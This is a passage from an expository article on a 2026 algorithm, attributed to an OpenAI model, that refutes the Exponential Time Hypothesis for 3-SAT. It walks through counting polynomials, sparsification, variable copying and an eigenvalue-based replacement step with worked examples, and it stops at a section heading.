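# The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis

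## What 3-SAT is, what the hypothesis said and what OpenAI proved

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, is a conjecture in computational complexity theory about 3-SAT, a puzzle whose variables can be true or false. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. According to the conjecture, the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially whatever the method, with each extra variable multiplying it, on average, by at least some fixed factor above 1. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the conjecture is false. One of its AI models had found the proof, which consists of an algorithm and an analysis of its running time.

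### Formulas, assignments and counts

A *literal* is a variable, such as $x$, or its negation $\neg x$ ("not $x$"), which is true exactly when $x$ is false. A *clause* is an OR of literals, so one true literal makes it true. A *k-CNF formula* is an AND of clauses with at most $k$ literals each (CNF stands for conjunctive normal form). An *assignment* sets every variable to true or false, and a *satisfying assignment* makes every clause true. The number of variables is $n$, and the number of clauses is $m$.

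*k-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment. *#k-SAT*, usually read "sharp k-SAT", is the problem of counting how many it has. 3-SAT and #3-SAT are the cases with $k = 3$.

Here is a formula small enough to solve by hand:

$$F = (x \lor y \lor z) \land (\neg x \lor y \lor w) \land (\neg y \lor \neg z \lor w)$$

$F$ has three clauses and four variables, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible assignments. A clause on three different variables fails only when all three of its literals are false, which happens in one of the eight ways to set those variables. The fourth variable can take either value, so each clause of $F$ rules out two assignments. In the table, 1 means true, 0 means false, and the four digits give the values of $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$ in that order.

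| Clause | Fails exactly when | Assignments ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| $x \lor y \lor z$ | $x=0,\ y=0,\ z=0$ | 0000, 0001 |
| $\neg x \lor y \lor w$ | $x=1,\ y=0,\ w=0$ | 1000, 1010 |
| $\neg y \lor \neg z \lor w$ | $y=1,\ z=1,\ w=0$ | 0110, 1110 |

No assignment appears twice, so $16 - 6 = 10$ assignments satisfy $F$. The answer to 3-SAT on $F$ is "yes" and the answer to #3-SAT is 10.

The subtraction worked only because the three clauses rule out different assignments. If the second clause were $(x \lor y \lor w)$, the assignment 0000 would break both it and the first clause. Subtracting two for each clause would then remove 0000 twice and still give 10, when the true count is 11. We can correct for overlaps between pairs of clauses, then among triples, and so on. But $m$ clauses have $2^m$ subsets, so a formula with more clauses than variables has more subsets to consider than assignments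 to try.

Counting a formula's satisfying assignments is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, since knowing the count is enough to tell whether it is zero. Counting can also be much harder. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives #2-SAT, where each clause has at most two literals, as an example of a problem that is easy to decide and hard to count. Fast algorithms for deciding 2-SAT have existed for decades. ETH is a conjecture only about deciding, so OpenAI's algorithm, which counts, does more than a refutation needs.

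The algorithm also needs the count in the form of arithmetic. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause $x \lor y \lor z$ has the value $1-(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)$, which is 0 if all three variables are 0 and 1 otherwise. Do the same for the other two clauses and multiply. The product is 1 for a satisfying assignment and 0 for any other, so adding it up over all sixteen assignments gives the count:

$$\#F = \sum_{x,y,z,w \in \{0,1\}} \bigl(1-(1-x)(1-y)(1-z)\bigr)\bigl(1-x(1-y)(1-w)\bigr)\bigl(1-yz(1-w)\bigr) = 10$$

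Dias and Lima (2026) call this the counting recipe in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* and base their plain-language account of the proof on it. The recipe does not reduce the work yet, because the sum still has $2^n$ terms. But the later steps rely on the fact that a polynomial, unlike a true-or-false formula, accepts inputs such as $\tfrac12$, 3 or a mixture of two variables.

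### Exhaustive search, and two ways to improve on it

The obvious method is exhaustive search, which goes through all $2^n$ assignments, checks each one against the clauses, and adds one to a counter whenever every clause is true. This takes very little memory, since the computer stores only the formula, the current assignment and the counter, but it is slow. A formula with 100 variables has about $10^{30}$ assignments, and a machine that checked a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

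A simple algorithm does somewhat better than exhaustive search. It picks a clause on three variables, tries only the seven of the eight possible assignments that satisfy it, simplifies the formula each time, and repeats with what is left. Each group of three variables then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the total is at most about $7^{n/3}$, or $1.913^n$. Shorter clauses that appear along the way only reduce the work. At 100 variables, this is about 85 times faster than exhaustive search but still hopelessly slow.

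Much cleverer methods lower the base further. The best randomized algorithms for deciding 3-SAT take around $1.31^n$ steps, ignoring smaller factors. At 100 variables that is about $5 \times 10^{11}$ steps, or nine minutes on the same imaginary machine. This is a large improvement, but it only lowers the base of the exponential, which ETH allows.

A running time of $1.31^n$ can be written as $2^{0.39n}$, whose exponent is 39% of $n$ at both $n = 100$ and $n = 10{,}000$. Lowering the base gives a smaller percentage, but one that still does not change with $n$. In a *subexponential* running time, the percentage falls towards zero as $n$ grows. For illustration, the exponent of $2^{\sqrt n}$, a running time no one has achieved for 3-SAT, is 10% of $n$ at $n = 100$ and 1% at $n = 10{,}000$. Formally, a subexponential running time, written $2^{o(n)}$, is at most $2^{f(n)}$ for some function $f$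 with $f(n)/n$ tending to zero.

### The conjecture, and why people believed it

ETH is the conjecture that for some constant $c$ above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. Lance Fortnow states it in essentially this way in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The bound concerns the worst inputs of each size, so easy instances have no bearing on it. *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (Vassilevska Williams and Williams, 2024) points out that in practice programs often solve satisfiability problems very efficiently, though some practical instances still take exponential time.

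The conjecture does not specify the value of $c$, so researchers could have lowered the base from 1.31 to 1.2, and then to 1.05, without contradicting it. ETH requires only that the improvements stop somewhere above 1 (in the usual notation, that $s_3 > 0$). It is stronger than the better-known conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies only that no algorithm for 3-SAT runs in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. An algorithm for 3-SAT with a running time of $2^{\sqrt n}$ would contradict ETH but not P ≠ NP.

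Nobody had proved ETH, and the case for it rested on failed attempts to find a fast enough algorithm. Vyas and Williams, in *On Super Strong ETH*, list three approaches to k-SAT: backtracking, of which the seven-way branching above is a simple case; local search, which starts from a guess and flips variables in broken clauses; and the polynomial method, which turns parts of the problem into polynomials and evaluates them at many points together. In the worst case, all three give running times of the form $2^{n(1-1/O(k))}$. The fraction subtracted in the exponent depends on $k$ but not on $n$, so these methods, which have little in common, all only lowered the base of the exponential. Vassilevska Williams and Williams told their students at MIT that to really understand why people believe in conjectures like ETH, one has to know the techniques for solving SAT faster. The evidence did come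 from those known techniques, so it could not rule out a faster algorithm based on an unknown one.

The other reason was how much the conjecture explained. In a 2018 lecture, *Genesis of ETH and SETH*, Paturi said that conjectures about satisfiability explain the lack of better algorithms for a wide variety of problems. One example is the search for a clique, a set of $k$ points in a network that are all joined to one another. Trying every set of $k$ points among $N$ takes time about $N^k$. If ETH is true, no algorithm can reduce the exponent to something that grows more slowly than $k$, so trying every set is essentially the best method. Brunner and colleagues put the number of lower bounds that rest on ETH in the hundreds, if not thousands.

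A sufficiently fast algorithm for clique, or for any of many other problems, would have refuted ETH. People had worked on those problems for their own sake, often without thinking of 3-SAT, and none of them had found such an algorithm. Each failure was in effect another failed attempt to refute ETH. I think these failures were good inductive evidence for ETH, even though it turned out to be false. The lower bounds that people derived from ETH were not evidence for it, because they assumed it.

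### OpenAI's theorem

The main theorem of OpenAI's paper, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reads as follows in the notation above. For every fixed $k$, a deterministic algorithm solves #k-SAT in polynomial space and in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

"Deterministic" means the algorithm makes no random choices and always returns the exact count. "Polynomial space" means its memory use stays below a fixed power of $n+m$, as in exhaustive search. The first factor in the running time is polynomial and covers work such as reading the formula. The constant hidden by each $O$ may depend on $k$ but not on $n$ or $m$.

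Only the second factor matters for ETH. Apart from the hidden constant, its exponent is $n$ times the ratio $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. This ratio tends to zero because $\sqrt{\log n}$ outgrows $\log\log n$, but it shrinks very slowly. With natural logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1 for illustration, the exponent is about 36% of $n$ at $n = 10^{100}$ and about 16% at $n = 10^{1000}$. It eventually falls below every fixed percentage of $n$, whereas ETH requires that there be a fixed percentage that no algorithm can go below.

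For formulas with at most $Dn$ clauses, where $D$ is any constant, the theorem gives a slightly better second factor, $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Accounts of the result quote different exponents, partly because of these two bounds and partly because the paper contains two algorithms. As Dias and Lima explain, the algorithm in the main text uses interpolation, which reconstructs a polynomial from some of its values, and has the exponent $n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$. An appendix proves the theorem's better bounds by another method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network. Both running times are subexponential, so the interpolation algorithm alone is enough to refute ETH.

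OpenAI's model had produced the proof by 17 October 2026, the date on the paper. OpenAI revised the paper on 25 October and announced it the next day in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Ryan Williams of MIT recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi before the release to understand and check the result, and the group prepared a more readable version because Impagliazzo had found the first one unreadable. OpenAI also released a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A second refutation, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), followed within a day.

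In its basic form, the interpolation algorithm starts with sparsification, which splits the input into many formulas with few clauses each. It then copies variables until none occurs in more than three clauses. In the central step, it replaces the counting sum with a family of altered sums that are easier to compute at selected points. It then uses interpolation to recover the exact count for each formula and adds the counts together.

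## Preparing the formula: few clauses and few occurrences per variable

The higher the degree of a polynomial, the more information it takes to recover it by interpolation. In OpenAI's algorithm, the degree grows with the number of times that variables occur in the formula. Variables can occur very many times, because a 3-CNF formula on 100 variables may contain any of 1,293,600 possible clauses with three different variables each. For k-CNF formulas on $n$ variables, the number of possible clauses grows like $n^k$. The algorithm therefore sparsifies the formula and copies variables before it interpolates.

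### Sparsification as a branching procedure

There is probably no fast way to replace the input with one equivalent formula that has few clauses, though that would be the simplest approach. According to the notes for MIT's *6.1420 Fine-Grained Algorithms and Complexity* (2024), a polynomial-time method that shrank every 3-CNF formula even to $n^{2.99}$ clauses would put the complexity class coNP inside the class NP/poly, which the lecturers do not believe.

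Sparsification splits the input into many formulas instead. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane proved in 2001 that this is always possible. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every k-CNF formula $G$ on $n$ variables, there are k-CNF formulas $G_1, \dots, G_t$ on the same variables such that

$$G = G_1 \lor G_2 \lor \dots \lor G_t, \qquad t \le 2^{\varepsilon n},$$

and each $G_i$ has at most $C(k,\varepsilon)\,n$ clauses. The constant $C(k,\varepsilon)$ does not depend on $n$. An assignment satisfies $G$ exactly when it satisfies at least one of the $G_i$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a formula on 1,000 variables splits into at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ formulas. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means fewer formulas, but each of them may have more clauses.

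To find the $G_i$, the procedure looks for many clauses that have a part in common. Suppose a formula contains the 1,000 clauses from $x \lor y \lor z_1$ to $x \lor y \lor z_{1000}$. Their common part is $x \lor y$, which is either true or false.

- If $x \lor y$ is true, all 1,000 clauses hold, so the single clause $x \lor y$ can replace them.
- If $x \lor y$ is false, every $z_i$ has to be true. The 1,000 clauses shrink to 1,000 *unit clauses*, which are clauses with only one literal, and these fix 1,000 variables at once.

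The procedure makes one new formula for the true branch and one for the false branch, both simpler than the original, and then treats them in the same way. In the literature, a group of clauses that share a common part is called a "weak sunflower". The common part is its heart, and the remainders of the clauses are its petals.

Dias and Lima's account of OpenAI's appendix on sparsification gives the rule for how many clauses must share a part before the procedure branches. The rule fixes a whole number $M$ of at least 2. The procedure branches when at least $M^j$ clauses of the same length share a part, where $j$ is the number of literals left in each clause once that part is removed. It deals with the shortest clauses first and, among clauses of one length, prefers the largest common part. For a 3-CNF formula this gives three cases, which the procedure tries in the order of the table.

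| Length of the clauses | Common part | Clauses needed | True branch adds | False branch adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two literals | One literal | $M$ | One unit clause | At least $M$ unit clauses |
| Three literals | Two literals | $M$ | One two-literal clause | At least $M$ unit clauses |
| Three literals | One literal | $M^2$ | One unit clause | At least $M^2$ two-literal clauses |

When none of the cases applies any longer, the formula is sparse, as Hirsch (2024) argues in *Boolean Satisfiability Lecture 4*. Each literal occurs in fewer than $M^2$ three-literal clauses and fewer than $M$ two-literal clauses, since otherwise the procedure would branch on it. There are $2n$ literals, so the formula has fewer than $2n(M^2+M+1)$ clauses, including unit clauses.

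The small number of final formulas is harder to explain. Each final formula comes from a path, a sequence of true and false branches, and a long path could in principle have exponentially many variants. It does not, because false branches are rare. In the following sketch for 3-CNF formulas, the procedure also deletes any clause that contains a shorter clause of the formula, since the shorter clause implies it.

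Each false branch that leaves one literal per clause adds at least $M$ unit clauses and so fixes at least $M$ variables. A path can fix at most $n$ variables before two unit clauses contradict each other. The formula then has no satisfying assignments, and the procedure can drop it. So a path contains at most $n/M$ such branches.

A path contains at most $O(n/M)$ false branches that leave two literals per clause. Because the procedure deals with short clauses first, no literal is ever in more than about $2M$ two-literal clauses. Each new unit clause can therefore remove at most about $2M$ of them, so only $O(Mn)$ two-literal clauses can appear on a path in total. Each of these false branches adds at least $M^2$ two-literal clauses, which gives the bound.

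True branches are more common, but each adds a clause with one or two literals, which limits them to $O(Mn)$. A path is thus a sequence of $O(Mn)$ branches with only $O(n/M)$ false ones among them. The number of ways to place those few false branches is

$$2^{O(n \log M / M)}.$$

Since $\log M / M$ tends to zero as $M$ grows, a large enough $M$ keeps the number of formulas below $2^{\varepsilon n}$. This $M$ depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on $n$, so the number of clauses stays linear in $n$.

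### Counting every assignment once

Whether one assignment satisfies several of the $G_i$ matters when counting the satisfying assignments of $G$, though not when deciding whether one exists. The most obvious way to write the two branches gives the wrong count.

The example formula $F$ from the previous section, which has 10 satisfying assignments, is enough to show the mistake. Its clauses $x \lor y \lor z$ and $\neg x \lor y \lor w$ share the literal $y$. Two clauses are too few for the real procedure to bother with, but the arithmetic is the same. In the true branch, $y$ replaces both clauses. In the false branch, it is tempting just to delete $y$ from both:

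$$F_{\text{true}} = y \land (\neg y \lor \neg z \lor w)$$

$$F_{\text{false}} = (x \lor z) \land (\neg x \lor w) \land (\neg y \lor \neg z \lor w)$$

$F_{\text{true}}$ has 6 satisfying assignments and $F_{\text{false}}$ has 7, so the sum is 13 instead of 10. The sum is too high because nothing in $F_{\text{false}}$ forces $y$ to be false. In the order $x, y, z, w$, the assignments 0111, 1101 and 1111 satisfy both formulas, so the sum counts them twice.

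The remedy is to add the unit clause $\neg y$ to $F_{\text{false}}$. This leaves it with 4 satisfying assignments, and $6 + 4 = 10$. (Both counts are over all four variables of $F$. The variable $x$ no longer occurs in $F_{\text{true}}$, but it can still take two values, and forgetting it would give 3 instead of 6.)

Dell, Marx and colleagues (2012) proved the counting version of the lemma in this way in *Exponential Time Complexity of the Permanent and the Tutte Polynomial*. In every false branch they add the negation of each literal in the common part. If the common part is $x \lor y$, for example, they add $\neg x$ and $\neg y$. An assignment that satisfies the formula then satisfies exactly one of the two branches. Since this holds at every branching, it satisfies exactly one of the final formulas, and

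$$\#G = \#G_1 + \#G_2 + \dots + \#G_t.$$

The change requires almost no extra computation. It adds at most $n$ unit clauses to each final formula, and these never cause another branching, because a unit clause has no smaller part for other clauses to share. Adding up the counts at the end is also fast, since Brunner and colleagues note that each count has at most $n+1$ binary digits. The algorithm can also generate the formulas one at a time and keep only a running total, so its memory use does not depend on the number of formulas.

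Dell and colleagues used the lemma to prove lower bounds. They showed that if #3-SAT takes exponential time, so do many other counting problems, and for this they relied on the fact that the hardest formulas are sparse. OpenAI's algorithm uses the same fact to get an upper bound, since it means that a fast enough algorithm for sparse formulas gives a fast algorithm for all formulas.

Sparsification preserves a formula's satisfying assignments, but not the number of clauses that other assignments violate. So, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, the new bound for general formulas does not carry over to Max-3-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many clauses as possible.

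Sparsification also does not preserve the polynomial that represents the formula. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) gives the example of a formula $\varphi$ and its repetition $\varphi \land \varphi$. Both have the same satisfying assignments, but if $g$ is the polynomial for $\varphi$, the polynomial for $\varphi \land \varphi$ is $g^2$. This change is an obstacle for a sum-check prover, a program that convinces a verifier of a count by answering questions about one fixed polynomial. An algorithm that only has to find the count can change the polynomial, as long as the sum over all assignments stays the same.

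### How large the constants are

The price of sparsification is the size of $C(k,\varepsilon)$. In the original lemma it was doubly exponential in $k$. Calabro, Impagliazzo and Paturi later reduced it to a single exponential, and the bound now in general use is

$$C(k,\varepsilon) = \left(\frac{k}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(k)}.$$

Hirsch makes the exponent explicit and bounds the number of clauses in which any one literal occurs by $(k/\varepsilon)^{3k}$. For $k=3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is $30^9$, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 multiplies the bound by a billion.

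At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit of $2 \times 10^{13}$ has no effect on 3-CNF formulas with fewer than about three million variables, because a literal in a formula on $n$ variables can occur in at most about $2n^2$ three-literal clauses.

### From many occurrences to three

Sparsification bounds the number of occurrences of each variable, but the bound is far above three, the maximum the interpolation allows. The next step replaces each occurrence of a frequent variable with a separate copy and adds clauses that force the copies to agree.

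In $F$, the variable $y$ occurs three times. Call the copies $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, and put one in each of the original clauses:

$$(x \lor y_1 \lor z) \land (\neg x \lor y_2 \lor w) \land (\neg y_3 \lor \neg z \lor w)$$

Then add a cycle of implications:

$$(\neg y_1 \lor y_2) \land (\neg y_2 \lor y_3) \land (\neg y_3 \lor y_1)$$

The clause $\neg y_1 \lor y_2$ means "if $y_1$ is true, so is $y_2$". If any copy is true, the next must be true, and so on around the cycle, so the copies are either all true or all false. The new formula has six variables and six clauses, three of them new. Its satisfying assignments correspond one-to-one with those of $F$, so the count is still 10.

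Each copy occurs once in an original clause and twice in the cycle, so a variable with a million occurrences becomes a million copies with three occurrences each. The variable $y$ had only three occurrences, which was already within the limit, so it did not need copying. Dias and Lima trace the technique to Craig Tovey, who used it in 1984 to simplify satisfiability problems.

The last implication, from $y_3$ back to $y_1$, is needed to preserve the number of satisfying assignments. Without it, the copies could also take the values 0, 0, 1 or 0, 1, 1, which would add 3 and 4 satisfying assignments respectively and bring the count to 17.

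If $k$ is larger than 3, the algorithm also has to shorten the long clauses before it copies variables. The same kind of error can creep in here. A standard way to split $a \lor b \lor c \lor d$ is to introduce a new variable $p$ and write

$$(a \lor b \lor p) \land (\neg p \lor c \lor d).$$

This is fine for deciding satisfiability. But if $a$ and $c$ are both true, $p$ can take either value, and the new formula counts that assignment twice. Altogether the 15 satisfying assignments of the original clause become 24. OpenAI's method treats $p$ as the output of an OR gate, which means that $p$ has to equal $a \lor b$. Three clauses are enough to enforce this:

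$$(\neg a \lor p) \land (\neg b \lor p) \land (a \lor b \lor \neg p)$$

The clause $p \lor c \lor d$ then replaces the original. Now $a$ and $b$ determine $p$, and the count is again 15.

### Why a constant factor is harmless and a logarithmic factor is not

A 3-CNF formula with $m$ clauses contains at most $3m$ literals, so copying produces at most $3m$ variables and $4m$ clauses. After sparsification, $m$ is at most $C(3,\varepsilon)\,n$, so the number of variables grows by at most a constant, though possibly huge, factor. Without sparsification, $m$ could be proportional to $n^3$, and an algorithm subexponential in the number of copies need not be subexponential in $n$.

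Write $N$ for the number of variables after copying. On formulas in which every variable occurs at most three times, the interpolation algorithm has a running time whose exponent is proportional to

$$\frac{N (\log\log N)^2}{\sqrt{\log N}}.$$

If $N = An$ for a constant $A$, the exponent is at most about $A$ times what it would be for $N = n$, so its ratio to $n$ still tends to zero. If $A$ is large, $n$ just has to be larger before the ratio becomes small.

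If $N = n \log n$, the exponent becomes roughly $n\sqrt{\log n}\,(\log\log n)^2$, which is larger than $n$, so the algorithm would be slower than exhaustive search on the original variables. The algorithm reduces the exponent of exhaustive search by only about a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$, while the extra variables increase it by a factor of $\log n$. An algorithm with running time $2^{\sqrt N}$ would still be faster than exhaustive search, because $\sqrt{n \log n}$ is far smaller than $n$.

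This limits which other problems benefit from the refutation. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses network problems whose solutions must be connected. A natural way to express connectedness in a formula is to arrange the points in a tree and record each point's parent. With $n$ points, each parent takes about $\log n$ bits to record, so the formula needs on the order of $n \log n$ variables. With that many variables, the new bounds do not give a subexponential algorithm.

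### One exponent for every k

Keeping $\varepsilon$ fixed would be enough to refute ETH. $C(k,\varepsilon)$ is then a constant, however large, and for large enough $n$ the work on each sparse formula also takes less than $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps. Shiva Kintali's simplified proof has this form. According to its abstract, which Cook (2026) quotes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 3-SAT can be solved in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$ for every fixed $\varepsilon$, up to a polynomial factor that depends on $\varepsilon$.

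OpenAI's theorem is stronger, since for each $k$ it gives one algorithm with one subexponential bound. This bound requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink as $n$ grows, which makes $C(k,\varepsilon)$ grow with $n$. Brunner and colleagues work out an extreme case, where $\varepsilon = n^{-\delta}$ for a small constant $\delta$. There are then only $2^{O(n^{1-\delta})}$ formulas, but each may have as many as $n^{1+C_k\delta}$ clauses, where $C_k$ is a constant that depends on $k$. That is far too many for an algorithm that cannot handle even an extra factor of $\log n$.

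So $\varepsilon$ has to shrink much more slowly, and the larger $k$ is, the more slowly it has to shrink. For the method as described so far, with sparsification and copies, Dias and Lima give the resulting exponent as

$$O\!\left(\frac{n(\log\log n)^{k+1}}{(\log n)^{1/(2k)}}\right).$$

This is subexponential for every fixed $k$, so it still refutes ETH, but the saving shrinks as $k$ grows. The denominator is the sixth root of $\log n$ for $k=3$ and the twentieth root for $k=10$, while in the main theorem it is $\sqrt{\log n}$ for every $k$.

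The algorithm for the main theorem avoids this loss by choosing its method according to the number of clauses, $m$. If $m$ is at most about $n \log\log n$, the algorithm in OpenAI's appendix works on the original clauses, without sparsifying the formula or limiting each variable to three occurrences. Its exponent is proportional to $(n+m)/\sqrt{\log(n+m)}$. This gives the main theorem's exponent when $m = n\log\log n$, and the slightly better exponent for sparse formulas when $m$ is at most a constant times $n$.

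If there are more clauses, OpenAI replaces them with *parity checks*. A parity check is an equation that holds when an even number of the clauses on some list are false. A single check can miss a bad assignment, such as one that makes exactly two clauses on the list false. OpenAI therefore builds the checks from error-correcting codes, which are designed to catch such combinations. The interpolation algorithm also has a version with parity checks, and that version achieves the exponent $n(\log\log n)^2/\sqrt{\log n}$ for all k-CNF formulas.

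Anthropic's algorithm is a particularly clear example of how $k$ can drop out of the main part of the exponent. It uses sparsification for general formulas, and its exponent is $O(k^2 n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})$. Majdoddin shows that the factor $\log\log n$ is the logarithm of the number of clauses per variable after sparsification. If that number is a power of $\log n$, its logarithm is a constant multiple of $\log\log n$. A larger $k$ raises the power, which changes only the constant.

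## The central step: replacing part of the counting problem using eigenvalues

After the preparation, each variable occurs in at most three clauses, but the counting sum still has a term for every assignment. The central step alters the sum so that it takes less computation. It replaces some variables in the clauses with mixtures of variables, chosen so that the formula splits into nearly independent pieces. The altered sum no longer equals the number of satisfying assignments, but it varies so regularly with the amount of alteration that the algorithm can work back to the true count.

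Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted follow-up proofs that, as Lance Fortnow remarked on the blog Computational Complexity, focus on simplicity rather than the best bounds. Kintali calls the central step *spectral replacement*, after the spectrum, the set of a matrix's eigenvalues. The version below comes from the interpolation algorithm in OpenAI's main text, as Dias and Lima restate it. Its replacement lemma does not mention eigenvalues, but eigenvalues measure how hard a formula is to split, which is the difficulty the lemma avoids. They also show why good mixtures are hard to find.

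### The count as a sum over a graph

The graph of a formula has a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that appear together in a clause. The clauses of the example formula $F$ contain the variables $\{x, y, z\}$, $\{x, y, w\}$ and $\{y, z, w\}$. Together they cover all six pairs of variables, so the graph of $F$ is the complete graph on four nodes, and each clause corresponds to a triangle in it.

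Write $\varphi_e$ for the polynomial of clause $e$, and call its value the clause's score. The counting sum is

$$\#F = \sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} \prod_e \varphi_e(x).$$

In terms of the graph, we write 0 or 1 on every node, multiply the scores of the triangles, and add up these products over all $2^n$ assignments. Each variable occurs in at most three clauses, and each clause contains at most two other variables, so every node has at most six neighbours.

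The sum takes much less computation if the graph has separate parts. Suppose 100 variables form two groups of 50 with no edge between the groups. Every satisfying assignment of one group can be combined with every satisfying assignment of the other, so we can count each group alone and multiply. That takes $2 \times 2^{50}$ trials instead of $2^{100}$, about 560 trillion times fewer. Programs that count satisfying assignments, such as sharpSAT and d4, look for such separations and store the counts of the parts, but hard formulas have few of them.

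### What eigenvalues say about splitting

The *adjacency matrix* $A$ of a graph has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where an edge joins the two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. For $F$, in the order $x, y, z, w$, it is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&1&1\\ 1&0&1&1\\ 1&1&0&1\\ 1&1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A number $\lambda$ is an *eigenvalue* of $A$ if $Af = \lambda f$ for some vector $f$ that is not all zeros. On the graph, $f$ assigns a number to every node, and $Af = \lambda f$ means that the numbers on each node's neighbours add up to $\lambda$ times the node's own number. In the graph of $F$, assigning 1 to every node gives a sum of 3 at each node, so 3 is an eigenvalue. Assigning 1 to $x$, $-1$ to $y$ and 0 to the other two nodes gives sums of $-1$ at $x$, 1 at $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so $-1$ is also an eigenvalue. There are three independent vectors with eigenvalue $-1$, so the full list of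 eigenvalues is $3, -1, -1, -1$.

If every node of a graph has $d$ neighbours, the largest eigenvalue is $d$. Write $\lambda_2$ for the next one on the list. In a graph with two separate parts, $\lambda_2$ is also $d$, because a 1 on every node of one part and a 0 on every node of the other is a second vector with that eigenvalue. If $\lambda_2$ is well below $d$, the graph is hard to split. More exactly, the number of edges between a set $S$ of nodes and the remaining nodes is at least

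$$(d-\lambda_2)\,\frac{|S|\,(n-|S|)}{n}.$$

The proof is short. Put the number $1-|S|/n$ on each node of $S$ and $-|S|/n$ on each of the others, and call this vector $f$. Its entries add up to zero. The two ends of an edge have numbers that differ by 1 if the edge leaves $S$ and by 0 otherwise, so the number of edges leaving $S$ is

$$\sum_{uv \text{ an edge}} (f_u-f_v)^2 = d\sum_v f_v^2 - f^{\mathsf T}\!Af \;\ge\; (d-\lambda_2)\sum_v f_v^2.$$

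The inequality holds because $f$ is perpendicular to the all-ones vector, and for such vectors $f^{\mathsf T}\!Af$ is at most $\lambda_2\sum_v f_v^2$. This sum equals $|S|(n-|S|)/n$.

For $F$ and the set $S = \{x, y\}$, the bound is $(3+1)\cdot 2\cdot 2/4 = 4$, which matches the four edges between $\{x,y\}$ and $\{z,w\}$. By contrast, a ring of 100 nodes has $d = 2$ and $\lambda_2 \approx 1.996$, so the bound for half of the ring is only about 0.1 edges, and cutting two edges is enough to separate one half from the other.

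Graphs in which $\lambda_2$ stays a fixed distance below $d$ as $n$ grows are called *expanders*. Take $d = 6$ and $\lambda_2 = 5$, and divide the nodes into ten equal groups. Applying the bound to each group shows that at least 15% of all edges run between groups. The obvious way to remove those edges is to try both values of a variable at one end of each. Each variable touches only six edges, so the algorithm must try both values for at least 7.5% of the variables. This percentage doesn't depend on $n$, and it rises slightly with more groups. An algorithm that splits the formula this way therefore has an exponent proportional to $n$, as ETH requires.

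More flexible ways of splitting have the same problem. Dynamic programming counts by working through a graph piece by piece and storing tables for the boundaries. It takes time exponential in the graph's *treewidth*, which measures how far the graph is from being a tree. This is very fast on a ring, but Dias and Lima use the expansion of the graphs of random 3-CNF formulas to show that their treewidth is proportional to $n$ when the formulas have enough clauses.

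### A replacement by hand

OpenAI's interpolation algorithm changes the edges instead of removing them. It introduces a number $T$, which Dias and Lima describe as a dial, and replaces a variable in a clause with a *blend*, a weighted sum of variables whose weights are polynomials in $T$. At $T = 0$ the blend is the original variable. At other values it may be a mixture or a different variable. Two occurrences of the same variable can have different blends.

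To split $F$ into the groups $\{x,y\}$ and $\{z,w\}$, change one input of each clause:

| Clause | Input | Blend | Clause at $T=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \lor y \lor z$ | $z$ | $(1-T)z+Tx$ | $x \lor y$ |
| $\neg x \lor y \lor w$ | $w$ | $(1-T)w+Ty$ | $\neg x \lor y$ |
| $\neg y \lor \neg z \lor w$ | $y$ | $(1-T)y+Tz$ | $\neg z \lor w$ |

Let $H(T)$ be the counting sum with these blends in place of the three inputs. The variables themselves still take only the values 0 and 1, and the blends go into the clause polynomials as ordinary numbers. For the four ways to set $x$ and $y$, adding over $z$ and $w$ gives:

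| $x$ | $y$ | Sum over $z$ and $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $(1-T)+(1-T)^2$ |
| 0 | 1 | $3$ |
| 1 | 0 | $2(1-T)$ |
| 1 | 1 | $3$ |

The total is

$$H(T) = 6+3(1-T)+(1-T)^2 = 10-5T+T^2.$$

At $T = 0$ this is 10, the number of satisfying assignments of $F$. At $T = 1$ it is 6, which can be computed without the table. The clauses $x \lor y$ and $\neg x \lor y$ together have two satisfying assignments on $\{x,y\}$, and the clause $\neg z \lor w$ has three on $\{z,w\}$, which gives $2 \times 3 = 6$.

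At $T = 1$, only two of the six edges remain, one from $x$ to $y$ and one from $z$ to $w$. The graph's eigenvalues have changed from $3, -1, -1, -1$ to $1, 1, -1, -1$. The largest eigenvalue now appears twice because the graph consists of two identical, disconnected parts.

Six is the value of $H$ at $T = 1$, and further information about $H$ near that point determines the right answer, $H(0)$. The full algorithm gathers such information at a few points where the sum is quick to compute, then interpolates. It never writes out $H(T)$ as a formula, because that would take as long as exhaustive search.

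### Why some links have to survive

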